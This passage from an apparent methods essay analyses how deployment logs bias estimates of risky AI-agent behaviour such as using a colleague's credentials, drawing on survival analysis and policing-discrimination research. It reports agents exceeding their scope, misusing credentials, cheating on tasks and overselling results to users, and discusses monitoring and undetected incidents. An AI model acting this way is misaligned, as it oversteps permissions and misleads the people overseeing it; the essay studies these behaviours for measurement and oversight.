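A user who sees the agent switch to a colleague's account may close the session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites *SWE-chat*'s finding that users interrupted agents mid-turn in 5% of interactions, although an interruption may have nothing to do with risk and need not end the session. When risky actions do end sessions, the log is missing later opportunities from the sessions in which the agent was most inclined to act.

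Suppose 100 sessions would each contain two opportunities if they ran to the end. Twenty are prone: the agent has a 50% chance of taking any opportunity it gets. In the other 80, it never takes one. Sessions might differ like this because of the task, the user's instructions or something the agent read early on. Every session ends as soon as the agent takes a risky action.

At the first opportunity, the agent acts in 10 of the 100 sessions, or 10%, and those 10 sessions end. The other 90 sessions reach the second opportunity. Ten of them are prone, and the agent acts in 5 of those 10, which is 5.6% of the 90. Pooling both opportunities gives 15 / 190 = 7.9%. If every session had continued, the agent would have acted at 20 of 200 opportunities, or 10%.

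The identity covers this case too. Of 200 possible decision points, 190 have an opportunity and 15 end in a risky action, so the covariance is 15/200 − 0.95 × 0.10 = −0.02. Dividing by 0.95 gives −2.1 points, the difference between 7.9% and 10%. (The 10% assumes that a prone agent stays equally ready after its first risky action. Lim and Neo's DeepSeek agent went back to the colleague's account after the user had objected, but another agent might have stopped.)

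The agent's readiness did not change in any session, so the fall from 10% to 5.6% does not mean that it grew more careful as it worked. In *Heterogeneity's ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) describe the general pattern in ageing groups of people, animals or machines. Those at highest risk tend to die or leave first, so the rate for the survivors can behave differently from the risk to any individual. They warn that taking the group's pattern at face value can lead to bad policy. A deployer who relaxed monitoring late in sessions because the log rate was lower there would be making this mistake.

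The error grows with the number of opportunities per session. If the same 100 sessions could each have up to ten opportunities, the agent would take about 20 risky actions at about 840 opportunities. The pooled rate would be 2.4%, while the rate without stopping would still be 10%. Nearly all the later opportunities would come from the 80 sessions in which the agent never takes a risky action.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the prone cases run out. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) simulated medical trials in which some participants had an unmeasured susceptibility to the outcome. When half the participants were ten times as susceptible as the rest and 57% of the total had the outcome, the estimated effect of a harmful treatment, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 38% too low. When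 only 14% had the outcome, the error was 6%. When susceptibility only doubled the risk, the error was about 2%, even though a third of participants had the outcome.

Their measure compares two groups of patients, so its percentages don't apply to a log rate, but the same reasoning does. If prone sessions acted on 5% of opportunities instead of 50%, stopping at the first risky action would lower the pooled rate only from 1.00% to 0.98%. But a low overall rate doesn't by itself keep the error small. Suppose each session has up to two opportunities, and the agent always acts in 2 sessions out of 100 and never in the rest. Those 2 sessions end at their first opportunity, so the pooled rate is 2 / 198, or 1%, when the true rate is 2%. The error is small when even the prone sessions usually continue without acting.

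Counting only the first opportunity in each session avoids the problem but ignores all later opportunities. *PropensityBench* avoids it by dividing by the number of scenarios, because a scenario stays in the denominator no matter how early its run ends.

If nobody stops the sessions, risky actions can instead bias the rate upward by creating further opportunities. Suppose all 100 sessions reach both opportunities, and each risky action at the first creates one extra opportunity. The agent takes 10 risky actions at the first opportunity, 10 at the second and 5 at the 10 extra ones, so the measured rate is 25 / 210 = 11.9%. If users stop some sessions after a risky action but miss others, the log contains both errors, and the net bias could be upward or downward.

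### Refusals that leave no record

The calculations so far assume that the log records every opportunity the agent meets. In practice, refusals leave fewer traces than risky actions. An agent that reads a file containing a token but doesn't use the token produces only an ordinary file read, while using it also produces a login and perhaps an alert or a complaint from a colleague. A dataset built from alerts or complaints will therefore include most of the risky actions and few of the refusals.

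In the 1,000-session example, the agent takes 10.18 opportunities and declines 57.82. If only a tenth of the refusals reach the dataset, 5.78 remain, and the apparent rate is 10.18 / 15.96 = 64%. The log rate was already about five times the random-placement rate, and losing the refusals raises it by another factor of about four, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

The effect is easiest to see in odds, here the number of opportunities taken divided by the number declined:

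recorded odds = true odds × (share of uptakes recorded / share of refusals recorded)

The true odds in the log are 10.18 / 57.82 = 0.176. Recording only a tenth of the refusals multiplies the odds by ten, to 1.76, or a rate of 64%. Recording half of the refusals gives 26%, and recording none gives 100% for any agent that ever takes a risky action. The estimate is too low when risky actions are harder to observe than refusals. If the dataset has every refusal but misses half of the uptakes, the rate falls to 8.1%.

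Missing refusals are harder to correct for than missing opportunities. Craiu and colleagues explain a distinction that the statistician Donald Rubin drew in 1976. If the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the data show, an analyst can avoid the bias by accounting for them. In the 1,000 sessions, opportunities depend on whether the agent widened its access, which a detailed log would show. But the chance can also depend on the missing value itself. A refusal is missing because it is a refusal, so no amount of detail about the session's history will correct the bias.

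To correct the rate, an analyst needs to know what share of refusals the dataset includes. With the full record of tool calls, the analyst could find every file read that returned a working token and check what the agent did next, whether or not anything raised an alert. A sample of sessions would be enough to estimate the share, but an analyst who has only the alerts cannot estimate it.

### A catalogue of incidents

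METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is an extreme case because it contains no refusals. The June 2026 version lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions.

Twenty-four of the incidents came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about its models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared 2 more anonymously. The other 18 came from METR's own capability tests. METR had found over 100 solutions there that it judged to be cheating, and picked the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review.

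The catalogue doesn't include the number of opportunities or sessions, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Proportions within it are not much more reliable. Elements of both overreach and deception appear in 25 of the 44 incidents, but that share depends on what METR found interesting and what companies chose to describe in detail. Anthropic's Mythos Preview accounts for 13 incidents and its Opus 4.6 for 1. That difference may reflect how much Anthropic wrote about each model, or how people used it, more than the models themselves.

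METR also notes that no agent in the 44 incidents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is a fair description of those incidents but weak evidence about incidents in general, because an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to end up in a catalogue of what people noticed. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

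One well-documented case in the catalogue is enough to show that agents sometimes behave in a given way, however the case came to light, and METR left out tests designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. The entries also show what forms the behaviour takes and what level of oversight would have stopped it, which can help anyone designing a monitor.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. The incidents alone can't show that this behavior was routine. METR's further evidence is the proportion of apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had cheated, but the denominator leaves out honest failures.

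Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at hard tasks. It cheats and appears to succeed in 10, succeeds honestly in 30 and fails honestly in 60. It cheated in 10% of its attempts but in 25% of its 40 apparent successes. The 25% figure is the right one for deciding whether to believe an agent that reports finishing a hard task, but it overstates how often the agent cheats when given one.

The same report says that METR knows of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. As with any zero in a log, without a count of opportunities this could mean either that agents are unlikely to take such actions or that they had few chances to.

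### Misalignment that developers noticed

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* has a much better denominator, with 20,574 sessions, but it records risky actions selectively, counting misalignment only when the developer visibly corrects the agent or objects. If a developer quietly undoes an unwanted change in the editor, or never notices it, the study doesn't count it.

The researchers used one language-model pass to find candidate episodes and another to check them, which kept 16,118 of 29,896. In 15% of the rejected candidates, the first pass had flagged an action that the developer neither requested nor visibly objected to. Another 13% came from sessions that ended before the agent could finish. Some of these were surely false alarms, since the first pass tended to apply its own standard of good behaviour. Rejecting them makes sense in a study of breakdowns as developers experience them,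 but an estimate of how often agents take risky actions then omits every action that the developer accepted or overlooked.

The selection also misses some kinds of failure more often than others, as *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* acknowledges. Developers tend to complain when an agent breaks an explicit rule, but they may fix a small coding error without comment. In the published results, 38% of episodes involve a broken constraint and 18% involve faulty code. If developers had objected to 80% of the broken constraints and 40% of the faulty code (invented figures), the two problems would have been nearly equally common.

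The study's entry rule also partly explains one of its headline results. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91% needed explicit pushback from the developer and only 3% ended with the agent correcting itself. But when an agent catches its own mistake before the developer comments, the developer usually has nothing to object to, so the mistake doesn't enter the data. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents catch their own mistakes.

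The study can support claims about how often developers in these sessions objected and what they objected to. Two annotators judged 93% of a sample of episodes to be genuine, so the total number of episodes is also a rough minimum for the misalignment that occurred. The study doesn't count the times an agent could have overstepped but didn't, so it provides neither a log rate nor a random-placement rate. Its sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and it underrepresents private projects and weaker agents.

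Reading whole transcripts removes the dependence on complaints. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language-model judge compared what the agent told the user with the evidence in the transcript, whether or not the user objected. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of *SWE-chat* sessions. This rate may be closer to a propensity than a rate of credential misuse would be, because almost any agent that reports on its work has a chance to exaggerate, which leaves less room for selection. Some selection remains, because an agent whose tests failed has more to exaggerate than one whose tests all passed, and the agent's earlier work helped determine whether they passed.

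## Why log rates can rank two agents in the wrong order

A deployer who uses log rates to choose between two models may rank them in the wrong order, because each agent helps determine its own opportunities. The ranking would still be correct if selection distorted both rates by the same amount, but the error can differ between agents in size and even in direction. The agent that is more willing to take risks can therefore have the lower log rate.

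### Two agents on the same work

In an invented example, a deployer tries out coding agents A and B on 1,000 sessions each, 500 hard and 500 easy, with one decision point per session. The opportunity is again a colleague's credential coming into view, and the log doesn't show which sessions were hard. Hard tasks use up nearly all of either agent's steps, so each agent sees a credential in only 40 hard sessions. On easy tasks, A finishes early and looks through other files, so it sees a credential in 360 easy sessions. B stops when the work is done and sees a credential in only 10 easy sessions. Both agents use credentials more readily in hard sessions, where they have more errors to get around, and A uses them more readily than B in both hard and easy sessions.

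| | Agent A | Agent B | Ratio A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake in hard sessions | 10% | 8% | 1.25 |
| Uptake in easy sessions | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| Opportunities (hard + easy) | 40 + 360 = 400 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 8 |
| Expected risky actions | 4 + 14.4 = 18.4 | 3.2 + 0.2 = 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Log rate | 4.6% | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Random-placement rate | 7% | 5% | 1.4 |
| Incident rate | 1.84% | 0.34% | 5.4 |

A is riskier than B in both hard and easy sessions, yet its log rate is about a third lower. This is because 90% of A's opportunities come from easy sessions, compared with 20% of B's. As a result, A's log rate is 2.4 points below its random-placement rate, while B's is 1.8 points above its own. The covariance between opportunity and readiness is negative for A and positive for B.

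The last three ratios have different uses. The log-rate ratio, 0.68, is the right one for planning a human review of each moment when a credential comes into view, and the incident ratio, 5.4, is the right one for comparing total misuse on this work. The ratio of 1.4 compares how the agents respond to the same opportunities, so it is the relevant one for propensity. As a measure of propensity, the log-rate ratio ranks the agents in the wrong order, and the incident ratio ranks them correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference.

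B's log rate is based on only three or four misuses, so chance could put the two agents in the right order. With 100,000 sessions per agent, the log rates would still differ by 2.2 points, but the standard error would be about 0.4, so A would almost certainly look safer in the log.

### Conditioning on something the agent affects

A causal graph of the mechanism has four variables: the choice of agent, the difficulty of the session, the opportunity and the uptake. Arrows run from the choice of agent and from difficulty to the opportunity, because both affect whether a credential comes into view. All three of these variables also have arrows to uptake. No arrow joins the choice of agent to difficulty, because the deployer gave both agents the same mix of work.

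Statisticians call a variable with two arrows pointing into it a collider, and they call restricting an analysis to cases with one value of a variable conditioning on it. A log rate conditions on a collider, the opportunity, because its denominator contains only sessions that had one. Across all 2,000 sessions, difficulty is unrelated to which agent ran the session. Among the 450 with an opportunity, a session of B's has an 80% chance of being hard and one of A's has a 10% chance, so part of the difference in their log rates comes from the difficulty of the work. This error is called collider bias.

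An agent can meet more opportunities without causing this problem. If A had met twice as many as B in each kind of session (80 hard and 20 easy), both agents' opportunities would be 80% hard, and the log rates would be in the right order, at 8.8% for A and 6.8% for B. The mixes differ only when switching agents multiplies the chance of an opportunity by different factors in different kinds of session. In the example, switching from B to A leaves the chance unchanged in hard sessions and multiplies it by 36 in easy ones.

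Log rates can also exaggerate the difference between two agents. If A met 360 hard opportunities and 40 easy ones, and B met 10 hard and 40 easy, the log rates would be 9.4% and 3.2%. Their ratio would be 2.9, about double the true ratio of 1.4.

### Records of people the police stopped

The closest worked-out precedent comes from research on racial discrimination in policing. Police records usually cover only the people officers stopped. To find out whether officers use force more readily against minority civilians, an analyst can compare the share of stops that involved force in each group. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this comparison is biased if race also affects whom officers stop.

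In their example, officers stop white people only when they see them commit a serious crime, such as assault, but stop nonwhite people whatever they are doing. The white people in the records then pose a greater physical threat on average, so force appears in a larger share of their stops. An analyst would conclude that officers are biased against white people. The graph has the same shape as the one for agents. The civilian's race corresponds to the choice of agent, the stop to the opportunity, force to the risky action, and the officer's unrecorded suspicion to difficulty.

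Knox and colleagues define an encounter as any sighting of a civilian by an officer. They sort encounters into four groups: those in which the officer would stop the civilian regardless of race, only if the civilian belonged to a minority, only if the civilian were white, or not at all. Records of minority stops mix the first two groups, while records of white stops mix the first and third. Knox and colleagues assume that the third group is empty.

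The same assumption for the two agents is that A would meet a credential in every session where B would. There are then 50 sessions in which either agent would meet an opportunity, and another 350, all of them easy, in which only A would. In the 50 shared sessions, A would misuse the credential 8.8% of the time and B 6.8%. A would do so in only 4% of the other 350, which lowers its log rate to 4.6%.

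Suppose the analyst asks how much race contributed to the use of force against the minority civilians whom officers stopped. Knox and colleagues derive the error in the simple comparison:

error = −(force rate in stops that would happen either way, if the civilian were white) × (share of minority stops that happened only because of race)

For the two agents, the bias is −6.8% × 350/400, or about −6 points. A direct calculation gives the same result. A misused credentials 18.4 times at its 400 opportunities. If B had run those sessions, it would have met 50 of the opportunities and misused credentials 3.4 times. Using A therefore added 15 misuses, or 3.75 per hundred of A's opportunities. The difference in log rates is −2.2 points, which is 5.95 points too low.

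Adding control variables doesn't remove this error, even if they make race as good as random at the start of an encounter. If officers stopped a minority civilian only because of race, the correct comparison is a white civilian they would have let pass without using force. Police records don't include such civilians, and the white civilians officers did stop are a poor substitute.

Knox and colleagues reanalysed about five million stops by the New York Police Department between 2003 and 2013. The simple method implied that racial bias led officers to handcuff 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians, whereas their correction gave about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of discriminatory uses of force against these groups from 10% to 39%. It depends heavily on ρ, the share of minority stops that happened only because of race, which they took from earlier research because the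 records provide little information about it. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later revisited the values of ρ behind one of the article's tables, so the corrected figures are best treated as rough estimates.

### A narrower question and a dispute over it

In the principal critique, *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that analysts can often avoid the problem by studying one decision at a time. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an officer's report and decides whether to charge the arrested person. Race may have influenced the arrest, but the arrest happens before the prosecutor learns the person's race from the file. Analysts can therefore compare how often the prosecutor would charge the people officers arrested if the file described them as Black with how often if it described them as white.

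This effect can be estimated from arrest records alone if two conditions hold. The first, which Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, the race in the file is unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make if the file listed one race or the other. The second, overlap, is that each set of characteristics occurs with both races. An analyst who has everything the prosecutor used can then compare cases that match except for race, even if the arrests were discriminatory. If the analyst lacks the officer's report, the estimate can be wrong, but Gaebler and colleagues regard this as the familiar problem of an omitted variable.

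For agents, the equivalent question is what would happen if the deployer swapped the models at the moment an opportunity appeared. Given A's 400 opportunities, B would take 40 × 8% + 360 × 2% = 10.4 of them, compared with A's 18.4, so this comparison ranks the agents correctly. However, it doesn't show how either agent came to have its opportunities, and B would be responding to a history produced by A.

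Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, reply that subset ignorability almost never holds when race affects stops and something unrecorded affects both stops and force. Even if an experimenter assigned civilians to encounters at random, subset ignorability would require the encounters that lead to minority stops to have the same average potential for force as those that lead to white stops. If no encounter leads to a stop only when the civilian is white, officers would have to be as likely to use force over jaywalking as over assault.

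When all three kinds of stop occur, the condition can hold only if the differences between them cancel out. In one of their constructed cases, minority stops are one-third assault and two-thirds jaywalking, and white stops are two-thirds assault and one-third white-only stops. Officers would use force against a minority civilian in 100% of the assault cases, 75% of the jaywalking cases and 50% of the white-only cases. The average rate of force is then 83% for both mixtures, but changing any one of these numbers makes the averages unequal. Without random assignment, the bias from selection would also have to cancel the bias from omitted variables exactly.

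Knox and colleagues add that if the world were drawn at random from any smooth range of possibilities, such a cancellation would have probability zero. This argues strongly against exact equality but less strongly against the critique, which claims only that the condition may hold approximately in some settings. In practice, the size of the difference between the mixtures matters, and for the two agents it is large, since A would take 8.8% of the opportunities that B met and takes 4.6% of its own.

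The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Knox and colleagues accept that subset ignorability holds automatically if race doesn't affect stops, or if the records include every common cause of the stop and the force. The second condition might nearly hold for a prosecutor working from a file. In a later revision, Gaebler and colleagues concede that police use of force is a hard case, because the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and it is hard to imagine changing the civilian's perceived race between those decisions.

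An agent is like the officer because the same model makes the earlier choices and the later one. It is also like the prosecutor because a language model decides from the text in front of it, and a complete log could contain all of that text. The remaining problem is a lack of overlap, since two agents will rarely arrive at the same text.

### Effects with the opposite sign

*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2021; a different team from the one behind *AGENT-RISK*) shows that the effect of race on police use of force among stopped people can mislead even when it is estimated perfectly. Race could make both stops and force more likely for minority civilians, yet its average effect on force among stopped people could still be negative.

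Their counterexample also applies to agents. Suppose agent B would meet an opportunity in 15% of sessions and take 10% of those it met, while agent A would meet one in 16% and take 11%. A is worse on both counts, and using A instead of B in every session would raise the incident rate from 1.50% to 1.76%. In 10% of sessions, an opportunity would arise whichever agent ran the session. In another 5% it would arise only with B, and in another 6% only with A. A is new and has run 1,000 of the deployer's 100,000 sessions.

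| Sessions with a logged opportunity | Number | Change in misuses if A ran them instead of B |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent would meet it | 10,000 | +100 |
| Only A would meet it | 60 | +6.6 |
| Only B would meet it | 4,950 | −495 |
| Total | 15,010 | −388.4 |

Using A instead of B lowers the chance of misuse by an average of 2.6 percentage points over these sessions. (Zhao and colleagues print −0.0039 because they don't divide by the total weight, but this doesn't affect the sign.) The example has no hidden difficulty and no sampling error. The average is negative because the log contains nearly all the sessions in which only B would have met an opportunity, and almost none of those in which only A would have. If A had run half of the sessions, using A would raise the average chance of misuse by 1.2 points. The sign therefore depends on how far the rollout has gone, even though neither agent's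 behaviour has changed.

The reversal can't happen if A meets an opportunity wherever B would. Knox and colleagues make the same one-way assumption about police stops. The assumption is strong for agents that work differently. For example, A may read more files while B more often chooses an administrator's tool, so each could meet opportunities that the other wouldn't.

### The bias factor

Zhao and colleagues recommend a measure that counts every encounter, including those that don't end in a stop. Their causal risk ratio is the probability that an encounter leads to force if the civilian is Black, divided by the probability if the civilian is white. It equals the ratio seen in stop records multiplied by a correction:

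causal risk ratio = naive risk ratio × bias factor

bias factor = (odds that a stop involves a Black civilian) / (odds that an encounter involves a Black civilian)

If force requires a stop, the rate of force per encounter is the stop rate times the rate of force per stop. Dividing one group's rate by the other's gives the naive ratio times the ratio of their stop rates. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of stop rates equals the bias factor, because the unknown overall stop rate cancels out. The calculation assumes that race is as good as randomly assigned to encounters, after adjusting for recorded characteristics.

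In the New York data, the naive ratio was 1.29, meaning that force was 29% more likely in stops of Black people than of white people. After the correction, Zhao and colleagues estimated ratios from 13.6 to 32.3. The range is wide because no dataset records whom officers see, so the researchers had to use general population surveys and surveys of contact with the police. They also repeated the analysis by precinct with census data, but the Central Park precinct had only 25 residents, and most people whom officers meet there presumably live elsewhere.

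In *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024) instead used aggregated mobile-phone data to estimate who spends time in each precinct. This changed the estimates substantially, although the people present in a precinct are still only a proxy for the people officers see.

A deployer with full session counts doesn't need a stand-in. Of the 450 logged opportunities, 400 are A's and 50 are B's, and each agent ran 1,000 sessions:

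bias factor = (400 / 50) / (1,000 / 1,000) = 8

Multiplying the log-rate ratio by this factor gives 0.676 × 8 = 5.4. The factor would still be 8 if A had run 3,000 sessions and B 1,000, because A would then have 1,200 opportunities, and (1,200 / 50) / 3 = 8.

The result is the incident ratio, which the deployer could have obtained directly by dividing 18.4 by 3.4. The random-placement ratio is 1.4, but the deployer cannot calculate it from these totals. The worst-case bounds on the random-placement rate are 1.8% to 61.8% for A and 0.3% to 95.3% for B. These ranges overlap, so either agent could have the higher rate.

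If we knew which sessions were hard, we could break down the difference between A and B more usefully, as Zhao and colleagues do when they split the effect of race into an indirect effect through stops and a direct effect. If A met only as many opportunities of each kind as B, it would misuse 4.4 credentials. Of A's 15 extra misuses, 14 come from its additional opportunities and one comes from its greater readiness to take them. A deployer could prevent most of the extra misuses by keeping A from browsing files once it has finished its task.

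### Where the analogy with policing fails

Researchers disagree about what it means to change a person's race while holding everything else constant, but a deployer can change the model behind an agent with a setting. If the deployer assigns incoming sessions to A or B at random, the comparison of incident rates is fair apart from chance. Random assignment doesn't fix the comparison of log rates, because agents affect their opportunities after assignment. Knox and colleagues make the same point about an ideal experiment in which civilians of different races meet the police at random. The two-agent example already had the balance that random assignment aims for, and its log rates still ranked the agents in the wrong order.

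Most deployers don't assign sessions at random. Users may send hard tasks to the model they trust most, so difficulty can affect which agent is chosen, and selection can begin before the agent acts. Han, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*, criticise both sides of the policing dispute for leaving out a similar early stage, the public's calls to the police, and for leaving out whether the person had committed a crime. In New Orleans, they found an apparent bias against white people. They suggest that callers over-reported incidents involving minorities, so police acted on a smaller share of those reports. The data can't confirm this explanation, but the same thing could happen to an agent whose users report every minor irregularity.

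The direction of the error is also harder to predict for agents. Knox and colleagues conclude that stop records understate discrimination partly because they assume that discretionary stops are no more likely to lead to force than stops officers would make of anyone. This is plausible when the discretionary stop is for jaywalking and the other is for assault. But nobody has shown that the extra opportunities an exploratory agent finds are less tempting than the ones every agent meets, and they might be more tempting, for instance if the agent explores mainly when it is stuck.

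An evaluator can also repeat a session, which nobody can do with a police encounter. The evaluator could run both agents many times from the same task and files to see how often each one meets an opportunity, and then estimate how much of the difference in log rates comes from tasks where only one agent tends to find a credential.

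## When statistical adjustment of the log can work

An analyst can sometimes recover the random-placement rate from a log by giving more weight to opportunities that arose in kinds of histories where opportunities are rare. The correction is valid if the log records everything that affects both the opportunity and the agent's response, and if every kind of history has some chance of containing an opportunity. The first condition is easier to meet for language-model agents than in medicine or policing, but the second is harder.

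### Weighting by the chance of an opportunity

In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, a credential came into view in half of the 100 sessions where the agent had widened its access, and in 2% of the other 900. One logged opportunity in a widened session therefore represents two such sessions, and one in an ordinary session represents 50. Inverse-probability weighting counts each opportunity that many times:

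weight = 1 / P(O = 1 | H)

| | Access widened | Access not widened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected opportunities | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Weight | 2 | 50 | |
| Weighted opportunities | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Weighted risky actions | 10 × 2 = 20 | 0.18 × 50 = 9 | 29 |

Dividing 29 by 1,000 gives 2.9%, the random-placement rate. The unweighted log rate was 15.0%.

To see why this works, take all the decision points with one particular history, h. The agent meets and takes an opportunity at a share P(O = 1 and Y(1) = 1 | h) of them. If O and Y(1) are independent among these points, that share equals P(O = 1 | h) × P(Y(1) = 1 | h). Multiplying by the weight cancels the first factor and leaves the agent's uptake at that history. Averaging over histories, in the proportions in which they occur, gives

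E[O × Y / P(O = 1 | H)] = P(Y(1) = 1)

A confounder is a variable that affects both O and Y(1), and the independence assumption holds if H includes every confounder. The formula also requires the chance of an opportunity to be above zero (positivity), because the weight is otherwise undefined.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 1,000² / (50 × 2² + 18 × 50²), or about 22, so the 68 opportunities provide roughly as much information as 22 placed at random. The rule assumes that uptake is about equally variable in both groups. The estimate from a single log of this size could still be misleading. There is about an 83% chance that the log contains no risky action in an ordinary session. If it then contained ten in widened sessions, the estimate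 would be 2.0%. One risky action in an ordinary session would raise it to 7.0%. Unlike the selection error in the log rate, this error shrinks as the log grows. With 100,000 sessions, the standard error would be about 0.2 percentage points.

### Sessions that never contain an opportunity

Now suppose that a credential never comes into view in the ordinary sessions. The log still shows that the agent would use a credential in about 20 of the 100 widened sessions, but it gives no evidence of what the agent would do with one in the other 900. The worst-case bounds on the random-placement rate are therefore 20 / 1,000 = 2% and 920 / 1,000 = 92%. A longer log from the same agent would not narrow this range.

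James Robins derived such bounds in 1989, and Manski did so independently in 1990. In *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014) illustrate them with 2,000 hypothetical HIV patients, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT. Five hundred of those 1,400 died, as did 500 of the 600 who did not take it, so the death rate was 48 percentage points lower among those who took the drug. Without further assumptions, though, the drug's effect could be anything from a 70-point reduction in the death rate to a 30-point increase.

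Extra assumptions narrow the range. If the patients who took AZT were at least as sick as the others, the drug cut the death rate by at least 48 points. A deployer might similarly assume that, given a credential, the agent would be no more likely to use it in an ordinary session than in a widened one, which lowers the upper bound from 92% to 20%. The deployer can't test that assumption with the log, because it contains no ordinary session with an opportunity.

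A sensitivity analysis shows how much the estimate depends on such an assumption. If u is the unknown uptake in ordinary sessions, the random-placement rate is 2% + 0.9 × u. A deployer who would accept a rate of up to 5% then has to judge whether u is below about 3.3%, which is a narrower and more useful question than whether the log is representative.

Effective sample size, the usual check for unstable weights, doesn't reveal the problem in this case. The 50 remaining opportunities all have a weight of 2, so the effective sample size is 50, compared with only 22 when the log contained some ordinary opportunities. As *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains, a high effective sample size means that a few extreme observations don't dominate the estimate, but the log may still have poor coverage of the cases that matter.

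Whether a larger log would help depends on why the opportunities are missing. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, a paper on clinical trials, distinguishes structural gaps, which persist at any sample size, from gaps that arise by chance in a finite sample. If the deployer's permissions prevent ordinary sessions from reaching any credential, the gap is structural. If ordinary sessions can reach credentials but rarely do, a larger log will eventually include some that do.

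### Earlier actions that affect later opportunities

Adjusting for widened access is correct when the question is how readily the agent takes opportunities, but it gives the wrong answer when the question is total harm. Suppose a new model widens its access in 20% of sessions, where the old one did so in 10%, and is otherwise identical. The incident rate roughly doubles, from 1.0% to 2.0%. An analyst who compares the models separately within widened and ordinary sessions will find no difference, because both models respond alike to a credential after the same kind of history. That comparison measures uptake accurately but leaves out the extra harm the new model causes by widening its access more often.

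When a question spans several steps, an analyst may need both to adjust for a variable and to leave it unadjusted. Robins worked on this problem from the 1980s, mostly with medical examples. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, describe dialysis patients who receive a drug for anaemia. Doctors give higher doses to patients with worse anaemia, and sicker patients tend to be more anaemic. An analyst therefore has to adjust for anaemia to isolate the effect of a later dose. But earlier doses also change the anaemia, so adjusting for it in the ordinary way removes the benefit those doses have through relieving it. It can also add collider bias of the kind that distorts comparisons of police stops.

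An agent can have the same structure. Seeing a first credential (O₁) might lead it to widen its access (L). Wider access then affects both whether it sees a second credential (O₂) and whether it uses that one (Y). Robins's g-formula handles this by following the order of events. The probability of any logged sequence is a product of four factors:

P(O₁) × P(L | O₁) × P(O₂ | O₁, L) × P(Y | O₁, L, O₂)

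Suppose the question is how often the agent would use the second credential if every session contained both. The first and third factors describe how opportunities arose in the log, and the question replaces them with certainty. Deleting them, setting both opportunities to 1 in what remains, and adding up over the values of L gives

P(Y = 1 with both present) = Σ P(L | O₁ = 1) × P(Y = 1 | O₁ = 1, L, O₂ = 1)

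The g-formula weights by how common wider access is after a first credential, so it keeps the first credential's effect on access. Ordinary adjustment would lose that effect because it weights by how common wider access is in the whole log. The g-formula requires that each opportunity be independent of the potential outcomes given the history up to that point, and that the next opportunity be possible after every history it uses.

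The choice of weights can change the conclusion. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, invented a cohort of 15,000 people and specified each person's outcome under every combination of two exposures. The outcome would occur in 48% of the cohort with both exposures and 66% with neither, so the exposures are protective. In the raw data, the figures are 51% and 39%, so the exposures look harmful. Ordinary adjustment for the condition between the exposures gives 59% in both cases, so they look irrelevant. The g-formula recovers the correct figures of 48% and 66%.

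Weighting gives the same answer by dividing by the two factors that the g-formula deletes. With more decision points, the number of possible patterns of opportunities soon exceeds what any log can cover. Ten points allow 1,024 patterns. Analysts then write an equation for how the average outcome depends on the pattern, for example by assuming that each opportunity raises the average by a fixed amount. They fit this equation, called a marginal structural model, to the weighted data. Shinozaki and Suzuki warn against confusing it with the model used to calculate the weights, because mistakes in the two models bias the result in different ways.

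Long sequences also produce extreme weights because the weights multiply across time points (Seya, Taguri and Ishii, 2024, *Estimation of time-varying treatment effects using marginal structural models*). If each of five decision points has a 20% chance of an opportunity, a session with opportunities at all five has a weight of 5⁵ = 3,125. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) reports that whole-sequence weights also become unusable over long responses and multi-turn sessions in research that reuses language-model logs. Researchers in that field often weight single turns or tokens instead.

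The random-placement rate avoids most of these problems because it concerns a single opportunity, so each decision point needs only one weight. Seya and colleagues caution that a model of recent exposures alone estimates a different quantity from a model of the full sequence. The model of recent exposures is the right one for uptake at a single point, but a deployer who wants to know how an agent would behave in a session full of credentials needs the full sequence.

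### What the record has to contain

A language model's next action depends on its parameters, the text it receives and a random draw. A log can record all of that text, whereas a medical chart may omit things that influenced a doctor's choice of dose, such as how ill the patient looked. If the log does contain all the text and the model is fixed, Y(1) varies between decision points with the same text only because of the random draws. Each draw happens when the agent chooses its action, so it can't have affected whether a credential came into view beforehand. A complete log therefore makes it plausible that there are no hidden confounders.

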